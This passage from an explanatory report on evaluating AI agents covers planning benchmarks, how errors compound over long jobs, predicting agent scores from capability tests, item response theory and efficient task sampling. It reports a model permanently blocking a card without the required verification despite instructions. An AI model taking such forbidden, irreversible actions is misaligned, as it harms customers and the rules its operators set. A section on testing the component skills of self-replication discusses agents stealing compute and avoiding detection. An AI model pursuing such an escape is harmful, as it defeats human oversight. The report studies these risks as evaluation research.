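| Unsolvable | 400 | Recognise that the task is impossible and refuse it |

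Every model scored lower on whole plans than on next steps. GPT-5 was correct on 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next steps, while GPT-4o was correct on 19.5% and 57.6%. The two settings use different cases, but Sun and colleagues also found a gap when they compared both settings on the same 300 samples. Irrelevant tools also lowered scores more on whole plans, where GPT-5 lost 22 points, than on next steps, where it lost about 7.

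A model can do well on one part of a capability and poorly on another. When testers made planning tasks unsolvable by removing a necessary tool, GPT-5 correctly refused 75% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16%. When they added irrelevant tools instead, Claude did better, getting 76% correct to GPT-5's 67%. A company choosing the better planner would need to know whether its agent is more likely to have irrelevant tools or to lack a necessary one.

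The planning benchmark used a language model to judge plans and didn't execute them. Sun and colleagues therefore took 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks and had three models refine their plans using the planning benchmark's criteria before acting. The refined plans led to better results. This is good evidence that better plans help agents finish jobs, but it doesn't establish that a model's score on the planning benchmark predicts how many jobs it will finish.

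### From good steps to failed jobs

Suppose a job has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes the job with probability

$$P(\text{job}) = p^n = 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

An agent can score very well on individual steps and still fail many jobs. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fail about 40% of ten-step jobs and finish fewer than 1% of 100-step jobs. To finish 90% of ten-step jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

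Errors are rarely independent, and the same average can then lead to very different results.

| How the errors fall | Average step success | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 5% at every step | 95% | 60% |
| Nine steps never fail, and one fails half the time | 95% | 50% |
| Nine jobs in ten go perfectly, and in the tenth every step is a coin toss | 95% | 90% |
| All ten steps fail together or succeed together | 95% | 95% |

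Correlated errors help here because they fall in the same few jobs and leave the others intact. If an agent's step scores vary from job to job, the simple formula will tend to underestimate it. If one step is much harder than the rest, the formula will overestimate it. Without any assumption about correlation, the step scores $p_i$ only confine the result to a range:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \le P(\text{job}) \le \min_i p_i$$

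If a task requires ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time, its success rate on the whole task can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. With twenty or more steps, the range is 0% to 95%, so step scores alone barely narrow down how often an agent will complete a long task.

These formulas treat every error as fatal. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, each step effectively succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)r$. Repairing half of them raises the ten-step result from 60% to 78%, and repairing 80% raises it to 90%. But an agent that checks its work may also spoil correct steps. If it spoils 2% of them while repairing half of its errors, the result is only 64%. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect. Extra reflection greatly improved whole plans but helped less with next steps, where models sometimes overcorrected.

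An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. The shop agent will probably notice when a database command fails with an error message, but a price in the wrong unit looks like any other price until someone checks the totals.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais review 27 papers on agent failures and conclude that agents that can do each part of a task don't reliably complete the whole task. On TravelPlanner, where a model must plan a trip that meets many conditions at once, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual conditions far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and adding outside programs to check the plans raised the best result to about 65%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the improvement from the checkers fits the expectation that agents complete more tasks when their errors can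 be caught and fixed.

An agent's success rate per step may also fall as the job goes on. Albayaydh and colleagues describe web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on less than 10% of the same tasks inside a longer history, often because they lost track of the goal. An agent that starts at 95% and loses one percentage point with each step would finish 37% of ten-step jobs, compared with the 60% predicted by assuming that its first-step rate holds throughout.

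### Predicting a banking agent from seven benchmarks

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether capability scores predict success on real jobs, using fifteen model services from eight families. It gives each model two profiles. The first has seven scores from ordinary benchmarks, which cover understanding a task, selecting information, using knowledge, integrating context, reasoning, monitoring its own errors and following output rules. In the self-monitoring test, for example, a model answers a question and then estimates the probability that its answer is right.

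The other profile comes from 1,451 runs, 96 or 97 per model, on banking tasks in τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. An AI annotator without access to the model's name or the final reward scored seven "operations": interpreting the goal, tracking the state of the task, planning, selecting actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors and stopping at the right time. Each operation got 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success and 1 for full success, and was left unscored in runs that gave no chance to judge it.

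Guo and colleagues then predicted each model's average reward on the banking tasks with ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty that keeps its weights small. To predict Claude models they fitted the formula without any Claude models, and they did the same for every other family. They measured success with

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (t_m - \hat{t}_m)^2}{\sum_m (t_m - \bar{t}_m)^2}$$

where $t_m$ is a model's real result, $\hat{t}_m$ is the prediction and $\bar{t}_m$ is the average of the models used to fit the formula. A $Q^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

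| Information used | Average error in reward (points) | Rank correlation | $Q^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families | 8.46 | – | 0 |
| Seven benchmark scores | 6.91 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Seven operation scores | 4.83 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Both profiles | 4.63 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The benchmark scores helped somewhat in predicting the rewards, and the operation scores helped much more. But the operation scores come from the same runs as the rewards, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. A tester has to run the jobs to get the operation scores, and by then the rewards are known too, so they are useful for explaining results rather than predicting them.

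Guo and colleagues also predicted each model's overall operation score from its benchmark results alone. They call the difference between the actual and predicted scores a "capability realization gap".

| Model | Predicted | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.3 | 68.9 | +6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | +6.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.2 | 62.8 | −0.4 |
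| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 65.1 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 54.8 | −13.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted score of the fifteen models but the second-lowest actual score. In another experiment, three models continued from the same saved points in 18 banking tasks. Gemini broke a rule at least once in six tasks, GLM-5.2 in three and Claude Fable 5 in one. Every time Gemini continued from one of these points, it permanently blocked a stolen card without the required verification, even when a prompt told it to check the requirements first.

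The gaps seem to be more than luck. When Guo and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups and calculated the gaps separately for each, the results had a rank correlation of 0.80. The gaps for monitoring progress were equally stable, but those for recovering from errors were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Yet a stable gap doesn't prove that a model has a capability and fails to use it. Both calculations used the same benchmark scores, so if a benchmark overrates Gemini, or if banking requires something that none of the seven benchmarks measures, the gap will appear in both groups.

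Fifteen models are also too few to estimate seven weights well. The predictions of the overall operation score have a $Q^2$ of 0.37 but a rank correlation of only 0.17. The published scores suggest that the gap comes from one weak model, MiniMax M3, which the benchmarks correctly place at the bottom. It accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over guessing the average, and leaving it out of the calculation lowers $Q^2$ to about 0.13.

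The results also depend on the penalty. Guo and colleagues used one penalty for every fit, chosen after exploring the whole set of models. When they instead chose it separately for each fit, using only the remaining families, the average error for the overall operation score was 7.99 points, worse than the 5.92 from guessing the average. Choosing a penalty from a dozen models is unreliable, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are useless, but it leaves the evidence for them weak. Every job was a banking task, so nobody knows whether the same models would have the same gaps on other kinds of tasks.

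### Predicting agent scores from a hundred cheap questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *PACE*. They predicted scores on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with images, and SWT-Bench, where agents write tests that expose bugs. For each benchmark, they chose 100 questions from a pool of about 44,000 in 19 ordinary benchmarks. They preferred questions on which models' results correlated with their agent scores, and ones that captured broad patterns across the pool. A linear formula then turned a model's answers into a predicted agent score.

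When each of the 14 models' scores was predicted from the other 13 models, the average error was 3.8 points. The predicted and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.81. A related formula picked the better of two models 84% of the time.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
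| SWE-bench with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

A prediction error can be small just because the models' real scores are close together. This may be why SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation. An uninformative prediction gives a better comparison. One of the simpler methods that Song and colleagues tried had a rank correlation of zero at its heaviest penalty, and its predictions were off by 7.5 points on average. Their own method's average error is roughly half that.

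At the prices Song and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $595, while most of the cheap questions cost less than two cents each. They estimate that using the questions costs well under 1% of a full evaluation, and about a hundredth of what a random sample of the real tasks would cost for the same accuracy. But someone first has to run the calibration models on the real benchmarks, which would cost nearly $18,000 for 14 models at Sonnet's prices. Song and colleagues used results from an existing leaderboard, and they recommend updating the set as models change.

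With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by chance. Lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and fits the formula in one step, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models it was fitted to and 5.7 points on other models. PACE's errors were 2.9 and 3.8, so choosing the questions separately reduced the problem. A developer could still train a model on the 100 questions and raise its predicted score without improving the agent, which is a reason to keep the questions private or change them often.

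### Why the two results are compatible

Song and colleagues chose questions because they predict the target, while Guo and colleagues chose benchmarks because they represent capabilities. Of the 100 questions Song and colleagues chose for SWE-bench Verified, 63 come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web screenshots, even though agents in SWE-bench Verified repair software and see no images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models especially well. The questions may track how strong or recent a model is, and so predict its score without explaining it.

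The tests also differ in which models they hold out. Eleven of the 14 models in PACE share a developer with another model in the set, so when the method predicts Claude Opus 4.6, it has already learned from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guo and colleagues removed the whole family, which makes prediction harder and is closer to the situation when a new developer releases a model. Including other models from the same family would help to predict large gaps that the family shares, such as the positive gaps of all three Claude models.

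The jobs differ too. Three of the four PACE targets involve software. All of the agents used the same scaffold, which removes a source of variation that Hardy and colleagues found to be large.

The two papers' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, PACE's predictions have an ordinary correlation of 0.61 with the real scores, so they account for at most 37% of the variance, about the same as the 38% that Guo and colleagues found for banking rewards. PACE's average correlation across all four targets is 0.74, which corresponds to a little over half of the variance, so an individual model could still do much better or worse than predicted. Rerunning PACE with whole model families held out would show how much of its remaining advantage comes from fitting on related models.

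### When the whole job is dangerous

For some capabilities, testing the component skills separately is safer than letting an agent attempt the whole task. The AI Security Institute has done this for self-replication, in which an agent copies itself to other computers and continues to run there. It tested skills the agent would need, such as obtaining computing power and moving a model's files.

If an agent succeeds at a necessary step of a task only 5% of the time, it can't complete the whole task more than 5% of the time. This holds only if there is no way around the step and the test gave the agent a fair chance. An agent that can't buy computing power might steal it, and one that fails with a small token budget might succeed with a larger one. The limit also applies only to a single attempt. With twenty independent attempts, the agent has a 64% chance of passing the step at least once.

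Passing every component test is weaker evidence than failing one. If an agent succeeds at each of five components 80% of the time, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, or about 33% if the successes are independent. The agent also has to connect the parts, for example by using an account it created earlier to rent a computer, and avoid detection throughout. Passing every test therefore leaves open whether the agent can replicate itself, but the tester can no longer rule this out by pointing to a missing skill. That may be reason enough to tighten security or to run the whole sequence in a sealed environment.

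### When a battery can replace whole jobs

A battery can replace end-to-end tests when a rough answer is enough and the new model resembles models that testers have already run on both. A developer with twenty versions of a model could use something like PACE to discard the worst fifteen and run the real tasks on the other five. An average error of 3.8 points is about what a random sample of 110 real tasks would give for an agent that passes half of them. On SWE-bench Verified, running those 110 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $130, while running the battery's questions would cost a dollar or two.

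A tester who needs more precision can run more real tasks, but adding more cheap questions soon stops helping. PACE's average error fell only from 4.0 points with 25 questions to 3.4 with 500. For the shop, which wants one agent for one kind of job, $130 is a small price for avoiding a mistake. If it had chosen a banking agent by predicted operation score, it would have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A battery of capability tests can help explain an agent's result, but a plausible explanation may be wrong. Guo and colleagues went back to saved points in banking runs, corrected or damaged one piece of the agent's work and let it continue. The average reward didn't change in 12 of 17 groups of cases. Finding a fault in a failed run therefore doesn't establish that fixing it would have made the run succeed. The operations behind that work may still be important, since a job with several errors can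 fail even after one is fixed.

Before a battery of capability tests replaces tests on whole jobs, its developers should publish predictions of how agents will do on those jobs, and they should do so before anyone runs them. The predictions should cover model families, scaffolds and kinds of work that weren't used to build the battery. They should also be more accurate than both the average score of existing models and an estimate from a sample of real tasks that costs as much to run as the battery. Showing that a capability explains an agent's performance requires an experiment that changes that capability. For example, a company that uses an agent for database migrations could give it a notes file, confirm that its memory score rises, and then check whether it completes more migrations. If the agent improves just as much on jobs that don't depend on memory, the notes file is probably helping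 in some other way.

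## Working out capabilities from scores on mixed tasks

Suppose the shop's agent has attempted fifty database moves, and the company wants to work out from the results whether memory, planning or tool use is causing the failures. Once someone has chosen a formula, it is simple to predict a score from known capabilities, but inferring capabilities from scores is an inverse problem that can have more than one answer.

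*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward hidden behind one of three walls. An agent has to act as if the reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and cross ramps to reach it. A failure could come from a problem with any of the three. But if the agent does well on hard memory tasks and hard navigation tasks, the likely cause is a lack of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight.

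### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Psychologists have a standard tool for the simpler case in which every item (a single question or task) draws on one ability. Item response theory gives the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. For a test-taker one point above an item's difficulty, the chance is 57% if $a$ is 0.3, 73% if $a$ is 1, and 95% if $a$ is 3.

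A tester starts with a table of which agents passed which items, and software finds the values of $\theta$, $b$ and $a$ that make the table most likely. An item that only strong agents pass gets a high $b$. An item that weak and strong agents pass equally often gets an $a$ near zero, so it hardly affects any agent's estimated ability.

This works less well for AI systems than for people. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the software has to set a zero point, often the average test-taker's ability. That average changes every few months for AI models, much faster than it does for people. The basic model also can't predict success on a new item, because the item's difficulty, $b$, is unknown until some agents have attempted it. An extension from 1973, the linear logistic test model, calculates $b$ from features of the item, but it still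 gives each test-taker only one ability.

### Two capabilities and two rules

With two capabilities, a tester also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an agent has a memory of 2 and a navigation of 0, and a task demands 1 of each. If the task is to get back to a room, the agent could remember the route or work it out from the signs, so one capability can make up for the other. The simplest rule of this kind adds the two margins:

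$$P = \sigma\big((2-1)+(0-1)\big) = \sigma(0) = 50\%$$

If the agent must remember which room holds a prize and also find its way there, it needs both. The usual rule is then to multiply:

$$P = \sigma(2-1)\times\sigma(0-1) = 0.73\times 0.27 \approx 20\%$$

Both calculations use the same agent and the same demands, so the whole difference comes from the rule. Test theorists call the first kind of rule compensatory and the second non-compensatory.

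| Memory | Navigation | One can make up for the other | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 98% | 27% |

The rule matters just as much when a tester works out a capability from a score. If an agent's memory is known to be 2 and it succeeds half the time, the additive rule implies that its navigation is 0, while the product rule implies about 1.8. A developer who believed the first figure might spend months improving navigation that was already good.

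The last row of the table suggests a way to test which rule holds. Giving an agent a notes file greatly improves its memory. If its success rate then approaches 100%, good memory can make up for poor navigation. If the rate stays below 27%, the agent needs to be good at both.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the demands of each question, so they didn't need a population of other models to estimate difficulty. The resulting dataset, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

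GPT-4o rated every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. For example, a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, although the arithmetic is no more demanding. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

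The scales run from 0 to "5+", and a written rubric describes each level with three examples. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble moved while she was away might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to be absolute. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie level $l$ to a group of $10^l$ people with a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer the question. A level-3 question would therefore need a group of about a thousand people.

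To measure a model's logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by the level of reasoning they require on that scale. They discard any question that requires a higher level of another ability, such as a level-2 logic question that needs level-4 chemistry. They then plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a falling S-shaped curve, and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

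That model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. This is an advantage over an average score, but the estimate still depends on the choice of questions. If most level-4 logic questions in the set also demand level-4 mathematics, a model that is poor at mathematics will seem poor at logic. High ability estimates are also partly guesswork. Some of the best models get abilities well above 5, although the scales stop at 5+. The curve-fitting assumes that every model scores zero at an imaginary level 20, and this assumption gets half of the total weight.

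The ratings also show what each benchmark tests. A civil-service examination said to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on almost every other scale too. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also did better at modelling minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

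### Predicting answers to new questions

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the probability of success from a question's 19 ratings. They compared it with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with another random forest that used an embedding, a numerical summary of the words.

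The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
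| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures. They do better on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially at estimating the probability of success. There, their estimates differed from the real success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, against 12 for the fine-tuned model. But the predictions lost the most accuracy for models trained to reason. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge such models.

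Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, published a summary, *ADeLe*, that gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85, and AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that were correct.

The random forest also never uses the ability profile. It learns directly from each model's past answers which ratings go with failure. To predict from the profile, Zhou and colleagues compare each ability $\theta_i$ with the matching demand $d_i$ and combine the results:

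$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(\theta_i-d_i)^r + g^r\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $r$ controls how the values are combined. With $r=1$ the formula is an ordinary average, so strengths make up for weaknesses. As $r$ falls, the lowest values count for more, and with a very negative $r$ only the lowest matters. Without guessing, the prediction for the memory and navigation example is 50% with $r=1$, 44% as $r$ approaches 0, and close to 27% with a very negative $r$.

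The value of $r$ hardly affected which questions the formula ranked as harder. AUROC was 0.741 with $r=1$, 0.757 with $r=0.25$ and 0.738 with $r=0$. It did affect the predicted probabilities, which were off by an average of 14, 11 and 21 points respectively. A profile is therefore a fair guide to which tasks are harder for a model, but a poor guide to how often the model will succeed.

Some of the random forest's success comes from ratings that have little to do with capabilities. Using only the ratings for unusualness, amount of work and guessability, it reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Without those three ratings, it reached 0.827 and 0.731, so the capability and knowledge ratings contain useful information, especially for unfamiliar material.

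### Inferring capabilities from an agent's behaviour

While ADeLe's models answered written questions, Burden and colleagues studied agents that move around a simulated 3D arena in search of rewards. They analysed the results of 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics competition on 69 simple tasks, without knowing anything about how the agents were built.

Their method, which they call a measurement layout, is a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of known and unknown quantities, with a probability rule for each link. The known quantities are the features of each task (the reward's size, distance and position) and whether the agent succeeded. The unknown ones are its navigation $N$, its vision $V$, any preference for left or right, and how erratic it is. Leaving out the noise term, the layout is roughly

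$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(N - \text{distance} - \text{position} + \text{bias})\times\sigma(V - \text{smallness})$$

Burden and colleagues chose to multiply because good navigation can't make up for being unable to see the reward, or vice versa. The software starts with almost no assumptions about an agent's capabilities and works out which combinations best explain the agent's 69 results. It gives a range for each capability instead of a single number.

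One agent, Juohmaru, succeeded in 54% of the tasks and failed more often as rewards got smaller and more distant. The layout estimated its navigation ability at 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale up to 5.3. Another, sparklemotion, succeeded in 36%, but its failures didn't follow the features of the tasks. The layout estimated its navigation ability at 0.40 ± 0.38 and its noise as higher than Juohmaru's. Sixty-nine results were evidently too few for precise estimates, even with only two capabilities. But when Burden and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the hidden results better than the agent's average score did, for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. Outside that range, the average predicts most results correctly.

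### Checking the answers against known abilities

Nobody knows the true capabilities of the competition's agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. They split into two teams. One invented 30 artificial agents with specified abilities and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tasks. The other saw only the results and tried to infer the abilities from them, using a larger layout with seven capabilities.

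The second team described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases. It did especially well with agents that understood object permanence but had one specific weakness, such as poor memory. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", which followed a simple strategy such as going to where the reward was last visible. Nothing in the layout represented such a strategy, so their successes counted as evidence of object permanence.

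The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for each capability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Capability | All 30 agents | The 13 agents built only from features in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

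For comparison, if the true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29. If they were all either 0 or 1, the same guess would give an error of 0.5. The errors for memory and flat navigation are good by either standard, but the error for ramps might be no better than a guess. For object permanence, the capability the tasks were designed to test, the layout did well only when it included every feature that affected the agents, and a tester can't be sure it does with real agents.

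### When scores can't separate two capabilities

One of the artificial agents had object permanence only in tasks with cups and passed just 10% of the others. According to the layout, it lacked object permanence and was also bad with platforms. The second conclusion was wrong but reasonable. The cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so an agent that couldn't handle platforms would have had the same results.

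More runs of the same tasks wouldn't have helped. Suppose every task demands memory and navigation equally, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The chance of success then depends only on the sum of the two capabilities. A tester couldn't distinguish an agent with a memory of 2 and a navigation of 0 from one with a memory of 0 and a navigation of 2, even after a million runs. If the tasks instead require both capabilities, a tester who varies the difficulty could eventually discover that one capability is 2 and the other is 0, but not which is which.

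A task that removes one of the demands distinguishes the two agents. If a task needs a memory of 1 and no navigation, the agent with the good memory succeeds 73% of the time and the other 27%, under either rule. Eleven runs with one of these agents would identify it about 95% of the time. Making navigation easier without removing it also works well when both abilities are required, but under the additive rule it helps both agents equally, so their success rates remain equal.

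For the cup and platform problem, a tester could add cup tasks with platforms. An agent that passes those can handle platforms. The same principle applies to a large set of questions, but no one can cover every combination of demands. ADeLe has 19 scales with six levels each, so it would need $6^{19}$ questions, or about 600 trillion. Questions that demand only one thing are also rare in ordinary benchmarks, so Zhou and colleagues settled for questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They acknowledge that their estimates can be less reliable when questions mix several demands.

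### Ratings by a model, on human scales

Five people rated a sample of ADeLe's questions and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with that consensus, depending on the scale, so a language model can apply the rubrics much as people do. But people and GPT-4o might both misjudge what makes a question hard for an AI system, so their agreement isn't evidence that the ratings are right. Zhou and colleagues say there is no true level to compare the ratings with, and they treat successful prediction as the other necessary test.

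GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its role as rater is probably not the reason, because its results were also the easiest to predict for the fine-tuned Llama and for the word embeddings on familiar tasks, and neither method used its ratings.

The scales come largely from research on people and animals. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list of ten human cognitive faculties. They concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and that AI systems probably have processes that people lack. A capability missing from the list would show up only as unexplained errors, or would distort the estimates of the listed capabilities.

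Zhou and colleagues compared their ADeLe scales with two other classifications, Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and a list of common uses of language models. With the formula that predicts from ability profiles, ADeLe reached an AUROC of 0.76, Bloom's taxonomy 0.70 and the list of uses 0.67. However, the two alternatives had only about six categories each, and neither was a list of capabilities drawn from how AI systems actually fail. Good prediction also doesn't require all of ADeLe's ratings. A random forest with the six most useful ones reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, so good prediction doesn't establish how many distinct capabilities the models have.

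### From single questions to long runs

ADeLe's questions are text, and Zhou and colleagues say few of them test interaction or adapting to events. The demands of a long job depend partly on what the agent does, unlike those of a question. A rater who sees only the instructions can't know whether the shop's agent will keep the remark about cents in a file, so the same job might need a separate memory rating for each scaffold.

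The closest attempt to extend this work to agents is a study by Guo and colleagues, who drew partly on ADeLe's list of capabilities when they tried to predict results on banking tasks. But they measured those capabilities with benchmark averages instead of ADeLe's method. Their reasoning score, for example, is the average score on two sets of very hard academic questions, which also require a lot of knowledge. They also didn't rate the banking tasks on the same scales as the models, so they couldn't compare a model's reasoning with how much reasoning a task requires. The study therefore didn't test whether demand ratings are useful for agents.

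Testing it would cost about $24,500 for each model, assuming 16,108 agent runs at $1.52 each, which is what GPT-5.5 cost per task on SWE-bench Verified. Zhou and colleagues found that a reduced set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles, and using it would cost about $9,400. The ratings can also help in choosing a much smaller sample, as in *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025). Burnell and colleagues suggest using item response theory to turn results on separate tasks into a score for each capability, but they haven't yet published such scores for agents. They also say that capability tests can't replace end-to-end tests of the work an agent will do.

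For some demands, a tester can measure the task instead of rating it, as Burden and colleagues did with the distance to a reward. The shop could record how many hours pass between the remark about cents and the moment the agent needs it, and count how many tables have to move in a particular order. It probably can't use its fifty old moves to separate memory from planning, because bigger databases take longer to move and also have more tables. It would learn more from a few quick moves with many linked tables, and a few slow ones with only two or three, than from another fifty of the usual kind.

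## Choosing which tasks to run when running all is too expensive

Large benchmarks also contain tasks that provide little information about an agent, and a tester can save money by skipping them. Researchers first did this with question sets. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) proposed Flash-HELM, which gives every model a few questions from the HELM suite and gives more questions only to the models near the top. It often cut computation by a factor of 100 or more with little change in the ranking. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, from 100 questions chosen with the help of item response theory.

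Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, so they can't be cut as much. A hundredfold cut would leave five tasks in SWE-bench Verified and less than one in Terminal-Bench 2.0. An agent's result on a task can also vary from run to run, and the past results used to choose tasks come from agents whose scaffolds may differ from the next agent's.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcomes*, applied the tinyBenchmarks method to five agent benchmarks. With 20 tasks from each, its estimates of the full scores were off by an average of 6.2 to 9.0 points across the benchmarks. A random sample of 20 tasks would be off by about 9 points for an agent that passes half of them. Their own method, DualViewEval, also accounts for how agents work, such as how often their tool calls fail and whether they check their changes. Its average error with 20 tasks ranged from 2.9 to 6.3 points, and was 3.8 points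 on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 professional tasks. Running all 480 once with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $10,900, so 20 tasks of average price would cost about $450.

DualViewEval may be less accurate for agents with a new scaffold than these figures suggest. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified with 36 agents, which combined each of three scaffolds with each of 12 models. They randomly split these agents into a group that DualViewEval learned from and a held-out group, so a held-out agent's scaffold and model had almost always each appeared in the first group.

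### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule, which is to run a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The reason comes from item response theory. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the information that the result gives about its ability is

$$I = p(1-p)$$

If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the variance of its pass/fail result is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.02 at 2%. A task helps to rank two agents only if one passes and the other fails. If each passes independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 50% but about 4% when $p$ is 2%.

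Information stays above half its maximum from about 15% to 85%. Ndzomga chose the narrower band because it removes roughly half of the tasks, not because the theory requires those limits.

The next table compares the filter with random subsets of about the same size. The figures are rank correlations with the full benchmark, averaged over several ways of holding out agents.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Filter | Random, average | Random, lowest |
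|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
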